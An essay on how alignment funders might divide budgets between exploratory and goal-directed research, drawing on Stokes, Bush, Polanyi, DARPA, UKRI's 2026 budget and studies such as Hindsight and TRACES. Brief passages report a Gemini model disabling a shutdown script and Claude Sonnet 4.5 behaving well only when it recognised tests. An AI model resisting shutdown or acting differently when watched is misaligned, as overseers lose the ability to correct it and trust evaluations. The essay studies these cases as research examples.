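# Balancing Exploratory and Goal-Directed Work in Alignment Research

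## The decision and the two kinds of work

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which funds such research, adds in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) that the systems should avoid harmful side effects and that people should keep oversight and control of them. Much of the worry is about future models, because a method that aligns today's models may fail on more capable ones, and nobody can test that yet.

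Most of the systems in question are large language models, which are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers have the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing. After each round, a procedure called the optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Developers then make smaller adjustments through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they continue the process on a chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts answers or whole tasks, and the optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from people's judgements of the answers,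 usually through a second model that imitates those judgements. Resolution, a nonprofit that alignment researchers launched in June 2026, calls RLHF today's primary alignment technique.

Developers design the training process that gives a model its abilities, but no one writes down the rules by which the finished model works. Researchers therefore study what happens inside trained models, a field called interpretability. As a model reads a text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts. They can also steer the model by adding or subtracting such a pattern while it runs, and watch how its behaviour changes. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few components, each of which ideally stands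 for one concept.

### Dividing a budget among unknown results

Funders and laboratories have limited money, researchers' time and computing power, which they must divide among projects whose results they cannot foresee. UK AISI's Alignment Project, a recent example, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. It then helped the shortlisted applicants sharpen their theory of change, the steps by which they expect the project to lead to safer AI. Sixty received funding, fewer than one in thirteen. The fund stood at £27 million. It offers access to computing power and mentoring as well as grants, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

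Private funders face the same choice with larger individual grants. In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to one organisation, Resolution, six weeks after their first conversation. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution will divide the money among several lines of research, which it calls "a portfolio of theory and empirics bets, all of which could fail".

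Neither announcement states what share should go to open-ended research. The share instead results from many separate judgements about people and proposals. It is hard to discuss whether that share is a good one until the two kinds of work are defined in a way that a funder can apply to an actual project.

### What settles the next step

In exploratory work, researchers choose the next step by what would improve understanding, with no practical target fixed in advance. In goal-directed work, they choose it by whether it helps solve a problem they named at the start. The difference is clearest when they find something interesting that has no bearing on the problem. Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park was racing to produce a commercial electric light when Edison, heating a filament in a vacuum, observed what physicists now call the Edison effect. He noted it down and went on working on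 the light. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, repeats the historian Nathan Rosenberg's remark that Edison might have shared a Nobel prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to think about it. An exploratory researcher would have stopped, but might never have finished the lamp.

So for any project, one can ask what the team would do with a striking result that did not help with the stated problem. What the team would do can differ from how it feels about its work or what it writes in its proposal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between "focused" and "exploratory" projects.

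Three other distinctions get mixed up with this one, including the distinction between theory and experiment. Some of the most single-minded work in alignment is theoretical, though many people associate theory with exploration. Resolution, for example, wants to prove guarantees for training methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The theorem would state that the method converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour, given enough training time and data. Such theorems exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so Resolution plans to prove the guarantee from assumptions about the training process. This work is goal-directed because a mathematician on the project picks each lemma to help prove the theorem.

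How soon a result becomes useful also doesn't determine whether work is exploratory or goal-directed. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) designs safety mechanisms for systems more capable than any that exist, and hopes for something comparable to the basic building blocks of cryptography. Its work is goal-directed because it addresses a named problem, even though the use is distant. RESI does expect that an impossibility proof will sometimes force it to restate a problem. An exploratory project that Christina Lu led in 2025 with Jack Lindsey, who heads an interpretability team at Anthropic, was much closer to use. It started from the question "What is the Assistant?", where the Assistant is the character that a chat model plays. According to Google DeepMind, the team tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then noticed that the main direction of variation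 in the activations seemed to measure how Assistant-like the model was being. This led to a practical question about existing models, which was whether keeping that measure high makes a model harder to trick into breaking its rules without making it less capable.

The size of the aim causes the most confusion, because people argue about it while believing they are arguing about curiosity. Under the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected that reasoning from theories of change steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. The same commenter also complained of a "marginalist" mindset, in which whole parts of the field no longer try to solve alignment at all. Someone replied that nearly all progress is marginal, so anyone who thinks small gains can be enough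 to succeed should prefer them. The reply may well be right, but it answers only the complaint about ambition, because small gains can also come from exploratory work. Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up when they found, by accident, components whose activity depended on whether the model knew any facts about the person or thing in the text. Steering with these components made a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or claim ignorance on an easy question. That was a modest finding from exploratory work. Extremely ambitious research can also be goal-directed, as RESI's programme is.

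### Stokes's two-by-two scheme

The political scientist Donald Stokes worked on an older version of this problem. American science policy had long relied on Vannevar Bush's distinction between basic and applied research, which people usually drew as a line with one kind at each end. Stokes asked where on the line Louis Pasteur belonged. Pasteur wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level, and he founded microbiology in doing so. Yet in his mature years every study he made was applied, whether to silkworms, anthrax in sheep, or spoilage in milk and wine. He was fully committed to both aims, so he belongs at both ends of the line rather than in the middle. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), Stokes proposed folding the line at its midpoint to get two separate questions.

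| | No concern for use | Concern for use |
|---|---|---|
| **Search for fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **No such search** | No name | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Niels Bohr had no immediate use in mind when he searched for a model of the atom. Edison, by Stokes's account, never let his staff at Menlo Park spend five minutes on the deeper significance of what they found. Stokes did not name the fourth cell, for research that seeks neither understanding nor use, saying only that it is not empty. He thought that how far research seeks understanding and how far it seeks use were both matters of degree, and that framing them as yes-or-no questions was a concession to people's love of dichotomies.

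The scheme itself doesn't show that a project in one cell is worth more than a project in another, though readers often take it as a ranking with Pasteur on top. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, says that Stokes never put Pasteur's cell above the other two or asked governments to favour it. That seems a little too strong, since Stokes's essay calls for a view of science that would "very much accent the importance" of work in Pasteur's cell.

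Much alignment research falls in Pasteur's cell because a model's rules come out of training. If engineers wrote those rules by hand, they could often fix bad behaviour without learning anything new about minds or networks. With a trained model, the practical question of whether it will do what we intend leads directly to the scientific question of how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a field that seeks to understand the mechanisms inside networks for both scientific and engineering purposes. According to Resolution, a very complete theory of deep learning would make certain alignment problems trivial. Stokes used a phrase from the historian Gerald Holton to describe this sort of research, which addresses "basic scientific ignorance that lies at the heart of a social problem".

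This means a funder can't usefully sort proposals by motive. Most alignment researchers, if asked whether they are after understanding or use, would truthfully answer "both", so nearly all the proposals would land in one pile. Sorting by how the next step is chosen still works, and it divides Pasteur's cell in two. Lu's study of the Assistant falls on the exploratory side. Google DeepMind's investigation of a Gemini model that sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down falls on the goal-directed side. The team wanted to know whether this was real misalignment or had a harmless explanation. They read the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting, formed a guess and tested it by changing the instructions. The model turned out to be confused about which instruction took priority, because it could not both finish its maths problems and let itself be shut down. Once the team stated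 plainly in the instructions that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Like Lu's study, the investigation produced understanding, but the team chose every step to answer a specific question.

Plenty of research falls between exploratory and goal-directed work. *The False Dichotomy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that some Europeans speak of "strategic research", where the goal is fixed and the tactics stay flexible. Projects can also change from one kind to the other. Suppose a team explores for two months and then spends four months testing a safeguard it found along the way. Two funders could report very different balances for the same research, because one who classifies projects by how they began would count this as one exploratory project, while one who counts months would count it as one-third exploratory.

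Narayanamurti, Odumosu and Vinsel (2013) raise a more basic objection in *RIP: The Basic/Applied Research Dichotomy*. They argue that sorting research by the researcher's motive at the time misses how knowledge develops. The inventors of the transistor won their Nobel prize partly for discovering the transistor effect, but they had to invent the device to demonstrate the effect, and both the discovery and the device led to decades of further discovery and invention. Sorting by the next step partly avoids this problem, because one can sort again each time the work changes direction, but it still doesn't predict what a result will lead to. The labels are also easy to misuse. Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, observe that researchers under pressure to show impact claim applications too early, while others invoke "basic research"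 to deflect fair questions about relevance. It is safer to look at how a team responded when something unexpected disrupted its plan.

### Three projects

Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang's 2025 project on fine-tuning is the easiest to classify. It was goal-directed, because after each failure they tried another approach to the same problem. Training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove, such as hints that the model is in training. They set themselves a test in which every example contained the cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed before they found a method that worked, which was to remove the directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept during fine-tuning. A sceptic could reply that they also changed datasets along the way. Research also tends to look more direct in hindsight, and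 Google DeepMind, whose researchers supervised the project, calls its own account of it "stylised".

The second case is harder to classify. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its existing alignment tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering pattern for "this is a test" from the activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. A Google DeepMind post uses this as its worked example of a focused project, and the audit did have a named problem, but the post also reports that the steering began as "I wonder what happens". Lindsey's team had good reason not to aim for a high rate, because searching for the pattern that produced the most misbehaviour would have ruined the measurement. Several patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out the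 bad behaviour, and the team had to keep exploring to see why. This was probably an exploratory experiment inside a goal-directed audit, so the label depends on which of the two is being classified.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project at Stanford, one of sixty that UK AISI funded in 2026, is about a new optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict. The team will test it at scale, check whether a change to the network's design makes it faster, and examine whether predictability gives any practical control over what a model learns. The project could be seen as an attempt to solve a named problem, unpredictable training, or as work on an elegant method for which alignment is one possible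 use. The first interpretation fits the published plan somewhat better, because the tests are specific and the last one bears directly on safety. But the plan doesn't say what the team would do if the optimiser proved perfectly predictable but useless for steering. The project would still count as goal-directed if they dropped it then, but if they continued because the mathematics had become interesting, it would have become exploratory and its funder would have to decide whether to keep funding it.

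## How science agencies have divided their budgets

Since the 1930s, governments have argued about how far to trust researchers' judgement over their own, for example by continuing to fund a project that has moved away from its goal. The funding arrangements they tried differed most in who chose the research question.

### Bush against Kilgore

Vannevar Bush is best known for separating basic from applied research, a distinction Stokes later revised, but during the Second World War he ran research that combined the two. He set up multidisciplinary teams and gave each a challenge, such as radar or the atomic bomb, to take from fundamental physics to production. Bonvillian (2019), in *The Connected Science Model for Innovation*, calls this "connected" science. The government chose the problems and left the methods to the scientists. Bush kept the scientists out of uniform and outside the military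 hierarchy because he had seen bureaucracy keep new technology from reaching the forces in the First World War.

For peacetime, Bush proposed nearly the reverse. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), he asked the federal government to pay for basic research, which he defined as work "performed without thought of practical ends". Funding would stay stable for years at a time, and universities would control the topics, staff and methods. A committee whose report Bush attached said such work needed protection because, under pressure for quick results, applied research invariably drives out pure research. Bonvillian describes the theory behind the plan as a pipeline, in which government puts basic science in at one end and products come out at the other, with the steps in between left unspecified. Bush presumably knew this weakness, since he had just run a war effort on the opposite principle.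 Bonvillian guesses that he expected deep cuts after the war and tried to save what he could.

Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia had been drafting bills for a federal science agency since 1942. He agreed with Vannevar Bush that the federal government should pay for research, but he wanted the public to have more say in what it got for its money. Under Kilgore's plan, the president would appoint the director, the states would share some of the money, and the government would own the patents on work it had funded. The agency would also support applied and social science. Bush wanted a board of scientists to pick the director, and he wanted the money to go to the best researchers wherever they were.

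In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's proposal, but President Truman vetoed it because it put public money beyond the president's control. The National Science Foundation opened in 1950 with a director whom the president appointed. Bush had asked for $33.5 million in the first year, but the foundation's first full-year budget was $3.5 million. By then the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health were already paying for much of the country's academic research.

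These agencies adopted Bush's principle of funding basic science, but his plan for a single body to oversee the whole portfolio failed. Bonvillian regrets the lack of coordination but admits it had a benefit, because separate agencies supported many different approaches and a mistake by one did not end research on a subject.

### Polanyi against Bernal

The British argument was more fundamental, because one side denied that anyone could plan science at all. J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1939) that Britain spent only about 0.1 per cent of its national income on research and wasted much of that through secrecy and poor organisation. He wanted Britain to spend far more and direct the money at needs such as food and health. His plan left room for fundamental research, and he expected scientists to revise it as they made discoveries.

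The chemist Michael Polanyi spent two decades opposing him. *The Republic of Science* (1962), his best-known statement of the case, compares scientists to many people putting together a giant jigsaw. If each takes a share of the pieces and works alone, almost nothing fits. If they all wait for orders from one person, only that person is looking for pieces that fit. They do best when they work within sight of one another, so that each can see what the others have fitted and decide what to try next. Polanyi thought that scientists coordinate this way by publishing, and that an authority choosing their problems could only slow them down.

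Polanyi recalled that in January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio what practical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded that July. The story supports Polanyi's claim that even experts can't foresee uses, but it also supports Bernal's position, because the bomb came from one of the most tightly directed research programmes in history.

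Soviet biology gave Polanyi stronger evidence. The Soviet state backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and in 1948 it effectively banned the subject. Bernal defended Lysenko, which did lasting harm to his own cause. But this was an extreme case, because officials dictated what scientists had to conclude. A funder that chooses a problem and accepts whatever answer scientists find interferes much less.

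British governments settled on a compromise called the Haldane principle, in which ministers set broad budgets and researchers judge individual proposals. Parliament wrote a version of it into law in 2017, in the act that created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI).

### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer, and compared the task with splitting the atom and reaching the Moon. Campaigners wanted a separate agency modelled on NASA. Many biologists disliked the comparison because NASA's engineers knew the physics before they started. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman said that an all-out effort on cancer would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

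The National Cancer Act of December 1971 kept the National Cancer Institute inside the National Institutes of Health but let it send its budget request straight to the president. Its budget rose from about $233 million in 1971 to $815 million in 1977. Much of the money still went to projects that researchers had proposed themselves. The most targeted part was a programme from the 1960s that looked for viruses that cause human cancers, in the hope of developing a vaccine. Its staff decided what work they wanted and hired laboratories to do it. In 1974 a review led by the biologist Norton Zinder criticised the programme as too closed, because some of the people who steered the contracts also received them.

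The programme never found a virus that explained most human cancers. But in 1976, research on animal tumour viruses by Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and colleagues showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene, and biologists began to look for the causes of cancer in the cell's own genes. Experience with animal tumour viruses also helped laboratories identify HIV within about two years of the first reports of AIDS.

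The war on cancer failed to deliver the cure that some campaigners had hoped for by 1976. John Bailar and Elaine Smith reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1986 that the cancer death rate, adjusted for the ageing of the population, had risen. They called the long effort to improve treatment "a qualified failure". The rate peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. Doctors learned to cure most testicular cancer and most childhood leukaemia, although much of the work on leukaemia came before the National Cancer Act of 1971. Nobody knows what the same money would have achieved without the war, but the record suggests that a deadline and a large budget could expand a field faster than they could produce the theory it lacked.

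### DARPA's programme managers

President Eisenhower created the agency now known as DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Bonvillian calls it the main heir to Bush's wartime model. DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires programme managers from universities, companies and the military for a few years each. A manager picks a problem, pays several groups to try different approaches, and moves money between them as results arrive. The research can be as basic as university research, but the manager funds it because it seems necessary for solving the problem.

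Researchers' freedom to explore depends heavily on how broadly the manager states the problem. In 1962 J. C. R. Licklider took over a DARPA office concerned with military command and control. He decided that the underlying difficulty was that people could not work with computers interactively, and he funded university groups to change that. This goal was broad enough to leave the researchers plenty of room to explore. Under his successors, the same office built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

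DARPA's 1971 speech programme had a much narrower goal. It gave several teams five years to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of a thousand words and an error rate below 10%. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976, partly by accepting only sentences that fitted a very restricted grammar. But the target had left out much of what DARPA wanted, and the agency declined to fund the follow-up that the researchers had expected.

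People who recommend the DARPA model usually have the success of the ARPANET in mind, which is a biased sample. In the 1980s, DARPA also spent about a billion dollars on a machine intelligence programme that fell far short of its goal. The agency could withstand such failures because other agencies kept training scientists and funding basic research regardless of what DARPA did. That support matters for anyone who copies the model, as the US Department of Energy did with ARPA-E.

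### Britain's 50% and 8.8%

A 2026 dispute over the budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) showed how hard it is even to measure the split between exploratory and goal-directed research. UKRI combines Britain's seven research councils with bodies that fund universities and companies, and it handles over 60% of the country's public research spending. In April 2026 it switched from dividing most of its money by discipline to dividing it by purpose, into what it calls buckets. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* lists £3,653 million for curiosity-driven research in 2026–27, £1,924 million for government and societal priorities, £1,638 million for innovative companies, and £2,004 million for shared support, such as infrastructure and training.

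In a diagram, UKRI (2026) gives the curiosity-driven share as 50.6% of spending on the three purposes, which excludes shared support. As a share of the whole budget, it is 39.6%. Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, defended the omission to MPs in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), saying that shared support divides among the three purposes in proportion. This is a reasonable assumption, since shared support includes facilities and international subscriptions that discovery scientists use heavily.

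The cosmologist Hiranya Peiris gives a much lower figure of 8.8% in *Discovery is not the opposite of application* (2026). She counts only the money that reaches investigator-led research through peer review. She doesn't show the calculation, but UKRI's allocation document lists £815 million for "applicant-led research", which is 8.8% of £9,220 million.

Most of the gap between the two figures is a block grant of £2,258 million that English universities receive by formula and spend as they choose. UKRI counts all of it as curiosity-driven, although Chapman told the MPs that it serves all three purposes and that tracing it would take a costly exercise at every university. Chapman later explained in *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI's budget between 2026 and 2030* that UKRI puts each funding scheme entirely into the bucket where it makes the biggest difference. Rathbone (2026), in *'High-level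 mapping' and past comparisons*, objects that the block grant is at best "non-Government directed", and that counting it as curiosity-driven makes the claim of over half look disingenuous.

| Counted as curiosity-driven, 2026–27 | Share of the three purposes | Share of the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| Everything UKRI includes (£3,653m) | 50.6% | 39.6% |
| The same without block grants (£1,395m) | 19.3% | 15.1% |
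| Applicant-led grants only (£815m) | 11.3% | 8.8% |

Neither headline figure measures exploratory work. An engineer can apply for a grant to solve a specific problem, and UKRI would call the project applicant-led. Peiris's figure leaves out research institutes such as the Laboratory of Molecular Biology, and fellowships, some of which pay people to follow their own questions. The true share is probably between the two figures, but UKRI doesn't collect the information needed to determine it.

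The allocation document also shows that UKRI's headline claim of "over half" for curiosity-driven research holds only for the first year. By UKRI's own method, the share falls to 46.9% in 2029–30, partly because UKRI is moving some schemes to other buckets. Applicant-led grants barely change as a share of the whole budget, going from roughly 8.5% in 2025–26 to 8.7% in 2029–30.

### The case for the restructuring, and Peiris's reply

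Chapman told MPs that the British economy had been flat for a long time and that research was the one asset that could set it apart. He said that under the old system nearly every council ran its own programme in fields such as AI, that these programmes sometimes duplicated one another, and that nobody was responsible for them all. He said a single programme with one person in charge would fix that. Ministers had also told UKRI to "do fewer things better". *Open letter from Ian Chapman to research and innovation community* argued that without hard choices UKRI would support nothing well enough for it to succeed.

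Peiris argues that discovery and application don't compete. Her main example is the British work on gravitational waves, which public money supported for over forty years before the first detection in 2015. The precision techniques behind the detectors also led to a gravity sensor that monitors volcanoes and a way of turning stem cells into bone by vibrating them. She says the same groups produced the discovery and the applications, so a funder that separates them loses both. Peiris chose this example because it went well, so it shows that this can happen but not how often long programmes succeed. Large estimates of the economic return on research don't settle the dispute either, because DSIT, then the science ministry, cites them too.

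Peiris's warning about lost expertise is better supported. Argentina has cut and restored its science budget several times, and according to Peiris, the researchers who emigrated after each cut did not return when funding was restored. Portugal cut doctoral fellowships by 40% during the eurozone crisis, and senior scientists there said that this undid decades of work. These are reports from the people affected, and they include no measurements of how long recovery took. Peiris also declares a stake in the outcome, since she has received UKRI funding and sat on the council of the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the part of UKRI that funds particle physics and astronomy.

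The anger was greatest at STFC. Its core budget is flat while its costs are rising, and Chapman admitted to MPs that it had started more projects than it could afford. It also missed an international deadline for hiring junior researchers in theoretical particle physics. Chapman and the science minister at the time, Vallance (2026), called this a mistake in a joint letter. By April STFC had awarded about 20 of these posts, compared with 41 in the 2022 round, though Vallance and Chapman promised more. A delay of a few weeks can do lasting damage, because a young theorist who takes a job abroad may not return.

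In July UKRI announced that the science budget for particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics would fall by 2.7% over four years. Support for running the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, Peiris's example, stayed at 100%. The particle physics advisory panel, PPAP (2026), pointed out that the comparison year was a historical low and that the figure left out cuts to infrastructure worth about 10% of the budget.

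UKRI also stopped prioritising e-MERLIN, the network of radio telescopes run from Jodrell Bank. In September the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to save the research there (Times Higher Education, *Burnham vows to save Jodrell Bank research following outcry*, 2026), but the October budget did not include a rescue. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, thought it right for the government to leave such decisions to UKRI. This view is awkward for defenders of curiosity-driven research, because a prime minister who overrules a research agency to save a telescope is still directing science.

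### Applying this to alignment

Alignment funders face the same labelling problem. Coefficient Giving's base grant to Resolution works much like a university block grant, because the funder chose the organisation and the organisation chooses the research. Classifying the whole grant under one heading repeats UKRI's problem. A funder that wants to know its real split between exploratory and goal-directed work has to ask who chose each research question, and state what total its percentages refer to. In an AI laboratory, computing power is the equivalent of UKRI's shared facilities. A laboratory that counted only researchers' hours could report a large share of exploratory work while using nearly all its processors for other work.

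The warning about expertise probably applies to alignment research too. Alignment researchers can easily find other work in AI, so a team may break up faster than a group of astronomers would. But the field is young and has less accumulated skill to lose, so rebuilding could be quicker.

The case for patience applies much less well to alignment research. Bush and Polanyi could count a discovery as a success whenever it came. If AI systems might become dangerous within ten years, a programme that needs forty will be too late. But the war on cancer is a reason to doubt that urgency always favours goal-directed work, because a deadline makes slow research less valuable without making a specific problem easier to solve.

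Alignment also has few funders. American science could tolerate bad judgement at one agency because researchers could apply to another, and DARPA's managers could bet on one approach while others funded the alternatives. Polanyi's jigsaw depends on people choosing their own pieces and seeing everyone else's. This is harder when a handful of organisations hold most of the money and AI companies keep some of their results private. If a funder that supports much of the field decides a question isn't worth asking, the question may go unstudied.

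## How often open-ended research leads to practical use

Whether it matters that a question goes unstudied depends on how often open questions lead to something people can use. Researchers have tried to measure this in two ways since the 1960s. Some trace successful inventions back to the research behind them, which gives the share of useful contributions that came from open-ended work. Others follow a body of research forward to see what share of it became useful, and only this method can produce a success rate.

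Nearly all of these studies compare basic with applied research. None sorted projects by how the researchers chose their next step, so the figures apply only roughly to exploratory work.

### Project Hindsight

By the early 1960s the US Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on science and technology since the war, and its research budget had critics. The department set up a study in response, and *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) is the final report. Teams of military and civilian specialists examined 20 recent weapons and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines and a transport aircraft, for science or technology that the previous generation of equipment had not used. They traced each new idea to its originator by asking its current users where it had come from, then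 asking that source the same question, and so on. Each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, counted as one event.

The teams had about three months for each system and documented 710 events, perhaps a third to a half of what a more thorough search would have found. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all the science had been done to meet a practical need. Two events, or 0.3% of the total, came from undirected research.

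Hindsight's distinction between directed and undirected research was close to the one between goal-directed and exploratory work. Directed research started from a problem and ended with a report to whoever had the problem, while undirected research started from an observed phenomenon and ended with a report to other scientists. But the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also classed research as directed whenever it was clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission, so an open-ended physics project inside a Navy programme could count as directed.

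The design made undirected research hard to find in other ways too. The teams concentrated on work done after 1945. Hindsight estimated that directed basic research took about nine years to be used in developing a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Development of one of the missiles, Hound Dog, began in 1956, so a discovery that took 20 years to reach it would date from 1936 and fall outside the study. The study also excluded anything that both generations of a weapon used, such as Newton's laws. And it counted every event equally, so the invention of the transistor counted no more than a new manufacturing technique.

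The final report acknowledges most of this. It warns against drawing conclusions about the value of basic science, and says people looking for a smaller amplifier would hardly have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics. It also describes a benefit that a count of events misses. About 10.5% of the contributors the teams identified had doctorates, compared with 1.2% of scientists and engineers in a survey of the defence and aerospace industry. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that a major payoff of undirected research came through what engineers had learned at university. That is plausible, but able people may simply be more likely both to earn doctorates and to invent things.

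### TRACES and the look-back period

The National Science Foundation, whose budget depended on the case for basic research, commissioned a reply from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES, covers the history of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic ferrites used in early computer memory, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas. The researchers set no limit on how far back they looked, and their history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895.

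TRACES classed about 70% of the events as non-mission research, which people did for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its use. Another 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% were development. Non-mission research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, and Hindsight traced events back only to roughly that point.

A rough calculation shows how much of the disagreement the look-back period can explain. In TRACES, about 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented events happened at least 20 years before the innovation. Suppose a Hindsight team had ignored all of these events, and all the development work came later.

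| Type of event in TRACES | Share of all events | Left after a 20-year cut-off | Share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-mission research | 70% | 21% | 48% |
| Mission-oriented research | 20% | 12% | 29% |
| Development | 10% | 10% | 23% |

The cut-off reduces the non-mission share in TRACES from 70% to about half, which is still far above Hindsight's 0.3%. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the classification rules and the choice of inventions.

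The two studies defined directed research differently. TRACES classed research as mission-oriented if it served a specific application, so work on a general practical difficulty could count as non-mission. Many of the most important scientific contributions in Hindsight were this sort of work, on information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propellants and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail what problems the design engineers faced. The same work could therefore count as directed in Hindsight and non-mission in TRACES. It belongs in Pasteur's cell in Stokes's scheme, and each study's rules tended to classify research in that cell as the kind its sponsor favoured.

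Hindsight also mostly examined upgrades to working products, such as the step from the Minuteman I missile to Minuteman II, while TRACES examined products that were largely new. It's not surprising that an upgrade draws mostly on recent engineering while a new product draws on older science. An alignment funder who wants to improve an existing method such as RLHF should probably give more weight to Hindsight, and one who thinks the field needs a replacement for it should give more weight to TRACES. TRACES also found cases in which work on a product prompted later non-mission research that the product turned out to need, so a funder who cut either kind of work would have lost some of the benefit of the other.

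### Comroe and Dripps, and the attempt to repeat them

President Lyndon Johnson said that a great deal of basic medical research had been done and that it was time to "zero in on the targets". Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, thought this was a mistake. For a study published in *Science* in 1976, they had physicians choose the ten most important recent advances in heart and lung medicine, then had specialists help them identify 529 key articles that had made those advances possible.

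The study reported that 41% of the key articles were not clinically oriented when the research was done, and that 62% described basic research, according to *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* (Greek and Greek, 2010). Greek and Greek oppose using animals in basic research and are hostile to the study, but they quote its results accurately. The two percentages differ because the first concerns the aim of the research and the second concerns the kind of understanding it sought. Even if every non-clinical article was basic, at least 21% of the articles must have been both basic and clinically oriented, so supporters of exploratory work and supporters of goal-directed work can both claim them.

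The weak point of Comroe and Dripps's study was its reliance on opinion. Richard Smith, a later editor of the *British Medical Journal*, noticed that their list of advances left out the discovery that smoking causes heart and lung disease. Other critics complained that they had not made clear whose opinions they had collected or what made an article "key". When Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the exercise in 2003 for advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, they relied much more on citation records and found that only 2% to 21% of the research was basic. A separate study of the papers behind clinical guidelines had put the share at 8%. Greek and Greek report that Grant's team called the original work "not repeatable, reliable, or valid".

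That verdict on the method seems fair, but the low percentages are also biased, because a guideline on treating a disease cites the trials that tested the treatment and usually not the physiology research that suggested it. Tracing the citations further back turns up older and more basic work, so the result depends on how far back the search goes, as it did with Hindsight and TRACES. Knowledge that has reached the textbooks is often not cited at all.

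A funder couldn't use even a backward study with perfect rules to learn which kind of research produces more for the money, because the study leaves out what each kind cost. Suppose that exploratory work supplied 20% of the important contributions to a field. That would be twice its share of the funding if it had received 10% of the money, but only half its share if it had received 40%. Hindsight made this comparison for types of organisation and found that universities, companies and military laboratories each produced events roughly in proportion to their funding, but it didn't compare directed and undirected research in this way.

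### Following promising discoveries forwards

Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis avoided part of this problem by starting with the research. They searched about 25,000 articles that six leading basic science journals had published between 1979 and 1983, and picked out 101 that clearly promised a major use in treating or preventing disease. Then they checked what had happened to each promise about twenty years later. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, gives the results:

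| Stage reached by 2003 | Number of the 101 |
|---|---|
| Tested in a published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a positive result | 19 |
| In licensed clinical use | 5 |
| In wide clinical use | 1 |

The one success was a class of drugs for high blood pressure, the ACE inhibitors. A success rate of 5%, or 1% for wide use, is low for findings that their discoverers thought were close to helping patients. Greek and Greek, who are critical of this record, quote a misleadingly low rate of 0.004%, calculated by dividing the single success by all 25,000 articles. Most of those articles promised no treatment, and the study did not measure other benefits, such as a laboratory technique or a diagnostic test. The 5% is too narrow a measure for exploratory work, because it covers only discoveries for which somebody could already see a use.

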